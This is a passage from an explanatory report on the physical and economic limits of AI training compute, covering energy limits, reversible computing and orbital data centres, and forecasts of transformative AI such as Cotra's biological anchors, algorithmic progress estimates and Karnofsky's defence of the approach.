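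The lowest values in the silicon estimate, 30 switches per FLOP at about ten times the Landauer limit each, imply the energy of 300 ideal erasures per FLOP. Its middle values imply 18,000. Allowing 1,000 erasures per FLOP is therefore optimistic for familiar kinds of circuit, though fewer are physically possible. This allowance gives 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, about 75 times the limit for silicon and 100,000 times present efficiency.

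The minimum energy for training also depends on the data. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) analyses one of the simplest kinds of training, fitting a straight line to data. The number of data points contributes most to the minimum energy. Precision also has a large effect, because the digits of a floating-point number are nearly random and discarding them loses a lot of information. The exponent, which records the number's scale, is more predictable, so erasing it takes less energy. Cleaner data also lower the minimum.

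### The energy for very large runs

Each year, the world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules of energy, the Earth receives 5.4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight, and the Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules. The table compares the energy for four training runs with these totals.

| Training run (FLOP) | Present efficiency (3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule) | Silicon limit, 4-bit (4.7 × 10^15) | Landauer limit, 1,000 erasures per FLOP (3.5 × 10^17) |
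|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 3 × 10^16 J: 0.005% of world energy use | 2 × 10^13 J: a negligible share | 3 × 10^11 J: a negligible share |
| 10^36 | 3 × 10^23 J: 500 times world energy use | 2 × 10^20 J: a third of world energy use | 3 × 10^18 J: 0.5% of world energy use |
| 10^41 | 3 × 10^28 J: 6,000 times the Earth's sunlight | 2 × 10^25 J: 4 times the Earth's sunlight | 3 × 10^23 J: 5% of the Earth's sunlight |
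| 10^45 | 3 × 10^32 J: 3% of the Sun's output | 2 × 10^29 J: 40,000 times the Earth's sunlight | 3 × 10^27 J: 500 times the Earth's sunlight |

A year-long training run of 10^29 FLOP needs about 1 gigawatt with the newest hardware. A year-long run of 10^36 FLOP would need 10 million gigawatts with the same hardware, which is infeasible. Hardware at the Landauer limit would need about 100 gigawatts for that run, about three times the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 30 gigawatts.

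Energy would also set a minimum price for compute. Ho and colleagues note that electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000 over five years, a tenth of the chip's price. If chips became almost free, electricity would be the main expense. At Ho and colleagues' electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy for 10^36 FLOP would cost $6 trillion at the silicon limit and $80 billion at the Landauer limit.

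The evolutionary figures are much harder to reach. A run of 10^41 FLOP would be barely conceivable on Earth even at the Landauer limit, and completing 10^45 FLOP in a year would take 500 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Lengthening a run reduces the power it needs only proportionally, so a run that lasts ten times as long needs a tenth of the power.

Time would limit some large runs before energy did. With the same batches and delays as in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's three-month example, latency would make a run of 10^36 FLOP on a dense model take 56 years, however much power was available. This limit applies to training one large network step by step, whereas a search that tests many separate candidates, such as a rerun of evolution, can do much more of its work in parallel.

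### Getting rid of the heat

Almost all the energy that goes into a computer comes out as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If nuclear power stations supplied another 10^16 watts for a run of 10^36 FLOP at present efficiency, the planet would have to radiate 8% more heat. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the Earth would eventually warm by about 2% on the absolute scale, or 5 to 6°C. Solar panels would add less heat, because some of the sunlight they capture would have warmed the ground anyway.

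Cooling also limits how tightly engineers can pack a machine. Earley points out that a computer's heat has to leave through its outer surface. If every operation releases a fixed amount of heat, the computer's total speed can grow only with its surface area. In a very large machine of this kind, only a volume equivalent to a thin outer shell could compute, and the rest would sit nearly idle.

Cooling chips on Earth doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, but a refrigerator has to move the heat from the cold chip to warm surroundings, and even an ideal refrigerator uses enough energy to cancel the saving exactly. At the Landauer limit, erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth as much energy as at 300 kelvin, but moving that heat into a 300-kelvin room takes another 99 hundredths.

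### Reversible computing

A reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit by keeping enough information at every step to work out the previous one. This can fill its memory with intermediate results. In the 1970s, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that the computer can work out the answer, copy it and then run the calculation backwards, which frees the memory without erasing anything. Earley notes that Bennett's method can run any ordinary program without an excessive amount of extra memory.

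In theory, reversible computing could greatly reduce the energy needed per token. *Photons = Tokens* calculates a minimum of 3.4 × 10^-20 joules per token by counting only the information in a model's output, about 12 bits. At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 2 × 10^-6 joules per token, some 10^14 times as much. Most of the difference is energy used to erase intermediate results, which a perfect reversible computer wouldn't have to erase.

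Reversible chips save energy by running more slowly. An ordinary chip changes its voltages abruptly and turns the stored energy into heat, while a reversible chip has to change them gradually to recover that energy. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), the share of energy that CMOS circuits can recover depends on how slow the changes are compared with the device's relaxation time, and recovering nearly all of it requires extremely slow changes. The energy lost per operation is roughly proportional to speed, so cutting it to a thousandth means running each component about a thousand times slower and using about a thousand times as many components to maintain the same total speed. Slower components would also lengthen the delays that limit the training of a single large network.

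Reversible machines still gain more speed from size than ordinary ones do. If each part works at speed r and loses energy in proportion to r on every operation, it gives off heat in proportion to r². The whole machine's heat is then proportional to volume × r². The surface can only release heat in proportion to its area, so r can be at most proportional to √(area / volume). The machine's total speed is proportional to volume × r, so it grows as √(area × volume). Making a reversible computer ten times larger in every dimension makes it about 316 times faster, compared with 100 times for an ordinary one. Earley proved that no design can do better than this square-root rule, apart from corrections at very small and astronomical sizes.

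Energy losses can't fall to zero. A well-known thought experiment describes a computer made of frictionless billiard balls that bounce off one another. Bennett calculated that turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would disturb the balls' paths enough to ruin the calculation within a few hundred collisions. Correcting such errors means discarding information, which takes energy. Tkachenko finds that a physical network could in principle produce answers with no energy loss if it ran slowly enough, but that writing its parameters during training always dissipates a few kT per parameter. The energy needed for training rises with the number of parameters and the amount of data, which also determine training compute.

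Practical reversible chips are at an early stage. In August 2025, the London company Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded, tested one that used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip for the same calculation. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes it as the first to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. Ordinary chips achieve about the same saving through a year of improvement. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) expressed doubt that conventional chips would benefit much from reversible logic, because wires and the amplifiers along them used 30% to 60% of the energy. Reversible logic would therefore need to be combined with better wiring to save much energy.

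The limits in the table's Landauer column therefore apply only to computers that erase information as they run. Reversible machines could exceed them, but nobody has shown that they could do so at a useful speed and price.

### How much room is left

Forethought estimates how far each source of progress could go from the position in early 2025:

| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
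| Chips of the present kind | 2 |
| Chips that approach the Landauer limit (includes the 2 above) | 6 |
| More chips, with power captured on Earth | 5 |
| Further chips, with all the Sun's power | 9 more |
| Better training methods and other software | 12 |

The figure of 2 orders of magnitude comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate, so it doesn't independently support that estimate. The figure of 6 assumes that hardware today performs 10^13 FLOP per joule and that each FLOP requires 10 bit erasures. If each FLOP required 1,000 erasures, about 4.5 orders of magnitude would remain.

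The figure of 5 for power on Earth combines two increases. Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3%, which could rise about 100-fold, and thought solar power could increase the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold. AI capacity had already reached 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, close to 1% of average world electricity use, so less of the 100-fold increase remains. The 3,000-fold increase would require capturing about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, so it is an extreme upper limit.

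Together, these assumptions would give AI between 1 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^15 watts. A single run using all of this power for a year could perform about 10^35 FLOP at present efficiency, a few times 10^38 at the silicon limit, and between 1 × 10^40 and 3 × 10^40 at the Landauer limit with 1,000 erasures per FLOP. A year-long run on Earth would fall short of the evolution anchor even at the Landauer limit, unless its chips were reversible or erased far fewer bits per FLOP.

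The allowance for training methods reduces the FLOP required rather than the energy per FLOP. Forethought compared the 10^24 FLOP a human brain performs in a lifetime with an assumed future training run of 10^29, which suggests 5 orders of magnitude of possible savings. It added 4 to 10 more because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning method, giving a range with a midpoint of 12. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead would reduce the first part to 2.7 and the midpoint to just under 10. This allowance is the least certain number in the table because both versions assume that a FLOP in a chip is about as useful as one in a brain.

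### Power from space

A solar panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, and Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that it produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX's *Starmind* says each satellite will supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average. A million satellites would therefore supply 120 gigawatts, enough for about 10^31 FLOP in a year at present efficiency if they could all work on one training run.

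At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, the satellites would weigh about 2 million tons and need some 14,000 flights of its Starship rocket. If each satellite lasted five years, replacing them would take about eight flights a day. Forethought calculates that launch costs would have to fall from about $1,500 per kilogram to $100 before orbital data centres cost no more than those on the ground. It expects them to provide little of the world's AI computing before 2030. At first they would probably answer users' requests, because the links between satellites are too slow for large training runs. According to International Business Times' *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy* (2026), Nvidia plans to launch its first racks for orbital data centres in 2027, each holding 72 of its newest chips and weighing about 500 kilograms.

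Satellites can get rid of heat only by radiating it. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates at most 460 watts per square metre, so radiating 120 kilowatts takes at least 260 square metres of surface. Forethought considers this manageable and puts cooling at 2% to 5% of the total cost.

The most extreme version of the idea surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a forum post, divides the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts by the Landauer limit at the temperature of empty space and gets 1.47 × 10^49 bit erasures a second. At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, such a computer would finish 10^45 FLOP in less than a tenth of a second. The post's author later accepted that reversible computing could exceed this figure. A commenter pointed out that cold surfaces radiate very little heat. To stay at 4 kelvin while giving off all the Sun's power, the structure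 would need a radius of 15% of a light-year. At 300 kelvin, the radius would need to be only 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but 10^45 FLOP would take about eight seconds.

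## Turning a compute figure into a date

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how large a training run somebody could afford each year. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec took a similar approach in 1988, using the brain's computing speed to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report used training compute instead of speed and added algorithmic progress.

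### The crossing point

A sufficiently large run becomes affordable when

S × P × A ≥ R

- S is the number of dollars that somebody will spend on one run.
- P is the number of FLOP a dollar buys.
- A is the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year.
- R is the requirement with the base year's algorithms.

The left side is the effective compute of the largest run. If it grows at a steady rate, the wait is

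years = log(R / E) ÷ log(g × a),

where E is the effective compute of today's largest run, g is the yearly growth in physical compute and a is the yearly gain from algorithms. At tenfold growth a year, a run 1,000 times too small becomes large enough in three years. Each further factor of ten in the requirement adds the same number of years, and how many depends entirely on the growth rates.

### Cotra's inputs and dates

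Cotra expected S, P and A to grow exponentially and then level off. In Epoch AI's summary of her inputs, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude, spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025 up to 1% of the largest economy's output, and the compute requirement halves every two to three years. *Transformative AI and Compute* adds that she capped the total algorithmic gain at one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

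A rough calculation for 2050 shows how these inputs combine. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so after 12 halvings of the price it would buy 4 × 10^20. One percent of American output would be about $500 billion, enough for 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If the requirement halves every three years, then after 30 years that run would be equivalent to one 1,000 times as large with 2020 algorithms, or 2 × 10^35 FLOP. That is slightly above the midpoint of her requirements. Her full model gave an 8% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

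*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that Cotra's model used single numbers for prices, spending and algorithms, which left out her uncertainty about them. It also called her price forecast too optimistic, since prices had recently halved only about every 3.5 years. With Cotra's own conservative inputs, affordable compute doesn't get very close to the evolution anchor by 2100. A reader replied that more uncertainty should also make very early dates more likely. Prices have since fallen faster than Cotra expected.

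In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. She had come to think that AI could transform the world once it automated most AI research, which requires less than automating nearly all remote work. She also found that a dollar bought almost ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed, because newer chips were faster, large companies paid less and developers used their chips more efficiently. At her growth rates, a tenfold difference moves the date by only about two and a half years, so most of the change must have had other causes.

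Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimize directly for a model that nobody has built yet. It also says that she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%.

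### Using evolution alone

A simplified version of Cotra's model leaves out the estimates based on brain-sized networks and the genome, and treats compute as the main obstacle. On that assumption, human-level AI would arrive no later than the date when a training run could match evolution's computation.

This version also leaves out algorithmic progress. It assumes that researchers will match nature's efficiency by the time they have the compute, which is plausible partly because of better algorithms. Lowering the compute requirement to account for those algorithms would count the same progress twice.

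The simplified model sometimes starts later than the first neurons. Rerunning human evolution might take 100,000 generations of a million people each. At 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, that comes to 10^35 FLOP, or up to 10^39 allowing for uncertainty. For a million generations of a billion mammals each, the range is 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP.

Suppose a developer eventually spends $100 billion on one run, and the compute a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year from 10^17 FLOP in 2020. The developer could afford about 3 × 10^38 FLOP by 2100, which covers most of the range for human evolution but not the range for mammals. It could afford 10^41 FLOP around 2120. If compute per dollar instead levels off after growing by six orders of magnitude, as Cotra assumed, $100 billion never buys more than 10^34 FLOP. Estimates based on evolution therefore give a latest date only if computing keeps getting cheaper for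 a very long time.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Some of the questions resembled the inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept its compute requirements unchanged.

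| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | Both too low by 2023 |
| Time for the price to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | About 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months since 2020 |
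| Time for the requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months, at threefold progress a year |

The cost of GPT-4.5 is an Epoch AI estimate from the discussion of *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 revision of Davidson's model. The two starting values for FLOP per dollar aren't fully comparable, because the tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The algorithms question was about image classifiers, which may improve faster than AI in general.

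With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median moved to about 2090, and the probability by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Their most aggressive answers gave a median of about 2065, and their most conservative gave one after 2100. Their forecast of slower spending growth accounted for more of the delay than any other input. So far, spending has grown much faster than in either the original forecast or the superforecasters', although both were meant to cover decades.

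The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in one year, whereas the model gave about 35% with their inputs. They also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in two main ways. The first is to choose a level of ability and see how much less compute newer models need to reach it. Usually only a few models are suitable for this comparison, so the result can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in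 a year.

The second is to fit a formula to many models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines test results into one scale of ability and estimates two numbers within a family of models. One, k, is how much ability rises for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The other, Δb, is how much ability rises in a year with compute held constant. The yearly gain in efficiency is then

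a = e^(Δb / k).

For Meta's first LLaMA models, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives a fivefold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval of two to ten. For Llama 2, the gain is fourfold, with an interval of one to ten. Small errors in k change the result a great deal because k is in the exponent.

In Epoch AI's review, several studies' central estimates of algorithmic progress run from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with very wide uncertainty ranges. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. That guess includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which the studies mostly miss because developers publish little about the compute used in them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, which is about three-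 to fourfold progress a year.

### From today's frontier to 10^36, 10^41 and 10^45

The calculation below starts at the end of 2026 with a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Physical compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, and algorithms improve threefold a year. In the slower case, both rates fall to 1.5-fold after 2030. Physical compute would grow at about that rate if spending stopped growing but chips kept getting cheaper at their recent pace.

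| What the calculation counts | 10^36 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP | 10^45 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current growth continues** | | | |
| Physical compute alone | 2040 | 2047 | 2053 |
| Also algorithmic progress from 2027 | 2034 | 2039 | 2042 |
| Also algorithmic progress since 2020 | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 |
| **Growth slows after 2030** | | | |
| Physical compute alone | 2067 | 2096 | 2119 |
| Also algorithmic progress from 2027 | 2044 | 2058 | 2069 |
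| Also algorithmic progress since 2020 | 2035 | 2050 | 2061 |

The rows that count progress since 2020 treat all three figures as the compute required with 2020 algorithms, as Cotra and Davidson do. Threefold progress each year for six years is a factor of 729, so a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The rows for physical compute alone are for readers who accept the simplified evolution model's reason for ignoring algorithms.

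Most of the dates that assume continued growth are impossible in practice. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and a site for a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost $145 to $250 billion. If costs kept rising at that rate after 2030, a single run would cost more than the world economy produces in a year by about 2036. Only reaching 10^36 FLOP in 2032 seems even remotely affordable. It requires a physical run of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, on a site that would cost $1 to $2 trillion.

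Forecasts for the next few years are broadly consistent with fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that if trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. But *Slowdown After 2028* argues that without a transformative commercial success, investors can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029, and repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050.

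Construction could also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a cluster and using it. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The estimate is for a company's whole stock of chips, not its largest run.

The next table compares the inputs by changing one at a time. The baseline is the slower case for 10^41 FLOP, with progress counted since 2020, which gives a date of 2050.

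| Input changed | New value | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Today's frontier run | Three times larger | 2048 |
| Physical growth after 2030 | 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold | 2042 |
| Requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 2035 |
| Requirement | 10^45 FLOP | 2061 |
| Algorithmic progress, 2020 to 2030 | 1.57-fold a year instead of threefold | 2058 |
| Algorithmic progress, 2020 to 2030 | 10-fold a year instead of threefold | 2035 |
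| Algorithmic progress after 2030 | None | 2069 |
| Algorithmic progress after 2030 | Threefold a year | 2041 |

The date depends most on the rate of algorithmic progress. Plausible changes in that rate after 2030 shift the date by 28 years, slightly more than the 26-year shift from raising the compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^45 FLOP. The rate up to 2030 adds another 23 years of uncertainty.

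At 50-fold a year, the top of the Epoch author's range, six years of algorithmic progress would make Grok 4's training compute equivalent to almost 10^37 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is more than Davidson's 10^36, yet AI still can't do all cognitive work. Either 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms isn't enough, or efficiency gains measured on today's tests don't carry over to everything transformative AI must do.

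### Why the measured rate may not last

Even threefold annual progress in algorithms becomes implausible over long periods. If the current rate continued to 2040, algorithms would improve by nine orders of magnitude from their 2020 level, well beyond Cotra's highest cap. If that gain applied equally to small models, a developer could match GPT-3 with 3 × 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 performs in less than a second. That is enough to train a model with 10 million parameters on 5 million tokens, the length of about 40 novels. A model that small almost certainly couldn't learn what GPT-3 knew. So either the gains are much larger for large models than for small ones, or progress must slow.

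*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the gains depend on scale. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Including others from published studies, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

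They then compared models of different sizes. Most language models now use the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in their smaller runs and 29 times as efficient in larger ones. They extended the curves to 2023's training runs and got a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold from all the improvements they considered. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and DeepMind's better balance between model size and data.

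On this account, much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from a few old inventions that help more as training runs get larger. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over a plain transformer, with no yearly progress. A forecaster who multiplies fast growth in physical compute by a fast rate of algorithmic progress may therefore be relying on the same growth twice. If growth in physical compute slows, algorithmic progress may slow too.

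But the evidence is limited. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the results by several orders of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also raises the possibility that progress is faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but lacks the data to test it. And as Epoch AI points out, models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, and larger benefits from scale can't explain that improvement.

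Better data may explain more of that improvement. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thought new algorithms, such as those for reinforcement learning, had begun to contribute more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested the idea by training small models with each combination of published training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and the newest methods 3.7-fold.

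Used together, the newest data and methods improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, with a combined gain of 7.9-fold compared with 21.7-fold from multiplying the separate gains. Multiplying the gains from many separate improvements is therefore likely to give too high an estimate.

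The 1.57-fold figure is probably too low for frontier models, since some methods help only in large runs and the experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But most of the gain from data came from selecting better text from the same web pages, which can't continue for ten orders of magnitude. Further progress would have to come from new sources of data or new kinds of algorithm, and past rates are weak evidence of how often researchers will find those.

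### AI that speeds up research

The crossing calculation assumes that growth does not depend on what AI can do. In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over the research behind that growth, so each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

How strong the feedback becomes depends on the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done on algorithms multiplies their efficiency by 2^r, the exponent r measures those returns. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does rises in proportion to efficiency. When past research adds up to Q, the time needed to double it is proportional to

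Q ÷ Q^r = Q^(1 − r).

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the one before, and the feedback weakens. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Epoch AI's review gives reasons to revise these estimates both up and down. Many assume that algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and would be several times higher if the true rate were tenfold. But some of the gains they attribute to research may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for that would lower them. The review's author now considers an explosive acceleration less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

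Crox's rerun of the model separates the effect of compute growth from that of the compute requirement. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the requirement was 10^36 FLOP and the economy was fully automated around 2040. Effective compute in that scenario initially grew about 2.5-fold a year, which Crox replaced with the 12-fold a year measured by Epoch AI.

He also lowered the requirement to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He judged that the best models of late 2024, at roughly 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from automating 1% of tasks to 20% would take two orders of magnitude, and that reaching 100% would take four more. Going from 2.5% to 100% would therefore take a little over five.

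| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

A lower requirement brings the date forward by about eight years with the original growth rates but only about six with the faster ones, because faster growth closes the same gap in less time. The 2.5% is a judgement, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible, which by the same reasoning puts the requirement between about 3 × 10^31 and 10^33 FLOP.

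In the version with both changes, effective compute rises by about ten orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029. This surge does little to bring forward the date when a high requirement is met, because it begins only when AI can already do nearly all the research. AI starts helping with part of the research before then. Davidson found that if the requirement is fixed and automation starts later, so that the transition is two years shorter, the transition ends three years later.

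More recent forecasters have replaced the biological comparisons. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. It estimates how much effective compute this would require, based on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete.

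## What the upper bounds do and do not say about timing

Suppose transformative AI requires R FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and there is good reason to think R is at most U. Let S be the effective compute of the largest training run anyone can afford, also measured in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Compute stops being the obstacle once S reaches R, which happens no later than the year S reaches U. It could happen much earlier, because R may be far below U.

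Estimating an earliest date requires a lower bound on the compute needed, and the best available one comes from training runs developers have already tried. Grok 4's training run, equivalent to about 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, didn't produce transformative AI. That result rules out little beyond what has already been tried.

U gives a latest date only if S eventually reaches it, and for the highest bounds that depends on better algorithms. The table compares three sufficiency bounds with the most compute one run could get, and gives the algorithmic gain since 2020 that would close each gap. The last three rows assume a year-long run using all the power that Forethought thinks AI could capture on Earth.

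| Supply limit for one run | FLOP | Gain needed for 10^36 | Gain needed for 10^41 | Gain needed for 10^45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible by 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 5 million | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^15 |
| All that power, present efficiency | 10^35 | 10 | 1 million | 10^10 |
| All that power, silicon limit | 3 × 10^38 | None | 300 | 3 million |
| All that power, Landauer limit with 1,000 erasures per FLOP | 2 × 10^40 | None | 5 | 50,000 |

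Without algorithmic progress, ordinary computers on Earth could not reach 10^41 or 10^45 FLOP, so we can't derive a date from either figure. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the total gain of roughly 700-fold would already bring 10^41 within reach of a world that had covered much of its surface with solar panels and perfected its chips, but such a world is a long way off.

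Both parts of the argument are uncertain. Suppose 10^41 FLOP has an 85% chance of being enough, and supply has a 70% chance of reaching it by a certain year. If the two are independent, the chance that compute is no longer the obstacle by then is at least 0.85 × 0.7, or about 60%. It may be higher, since the compute required, R, could be far below 10^41 FLOP.

### How a ceiling changes a forecast

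A ceiling can affect a forecast for the next few years even if nobody ever does a training run that large. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the requirement is between 10^27 FLOP and some ceiling, and treats each order of magnitude in between as equally likely. If the ceiling is 10^36, the range covers nine orders of magnitude, and the next two, up to 10^29 FLOP, get 22% of the probability. Raising the ceiling to 10^45 doubles the range to eighteen orders of magnitude and cuts that share to 11%.

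The difference grows as training runs get larger without success, because the remaining probability has fewer places to go:

| Orders of magnitude crossed without success | Chance for the next two, ceiling of 10^36 | Ceiling of 10^41 | Ceiling of 10^45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 29% | 17% | 13% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 14% |
| 6 | 67% | 25% | 17% |

Those two orders of magnitude take about 20 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and almost six years if it grows 2.25-fold a year, the slower pace assumed earlier for the years after 2030.

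The share also depends on the starting point. The ceilings are in 2020 terms, but the starting point of 10^27 FLOP is close to the physical size of today's largest runs. In 2020 terms, the frontier is 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP. Starting there raises the share for the next two orders of magnitude to 31% with the lower ceiling and 13% with the higher one.

An even spread also makes a requirement just below the ceiling as likely as one just above today's frontier. That is hard to defend for the evolutionary figures, because researchers have obvious advantages over natural selection. If the probability instead falls in a straight line from a peak at 10^27 to zero at 10^45, the first two orders of magnitude contain 21% of it. An even spread up to 10^36 gives them almost the same share, so a very high ceiling does not necessarily mean a long wait.

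A soft ceiling needs some probability above it. Keeping 10% for requirements over 10^36 FLOP leaves 10% for each of the nine orders of magnitude below, and lowers the share for the next two orders of magnitude only from 22% to 20%. The reserve would matter more if runs reached 10^35 FLOP without success, because the remaining probability would then be split evenly between the last order of magnitude below the ceiling and everything above it.

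### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it commissioned Cotra's report, thinks critics often misread what the biological comparisons are for. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of their specific criticisms. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error, and expects narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter.

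He uses the model to judge which dates would be surprising:

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathize with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Cotra projects that by 2060 somebody could afford to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a very long time to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had 40 years to improve algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if that weren't enough. He normally translates mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thinks such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. Cotra also projects that by 2100 somebody could afford to repeat all the computation of animal evolution.

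Cotra had made a similar argument, which Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. If several routes lead to transformative AI, it arrives by whichever becomes practical first:

arrival date = earliest of (date by big training run, date by route 2, date by route 3, …).

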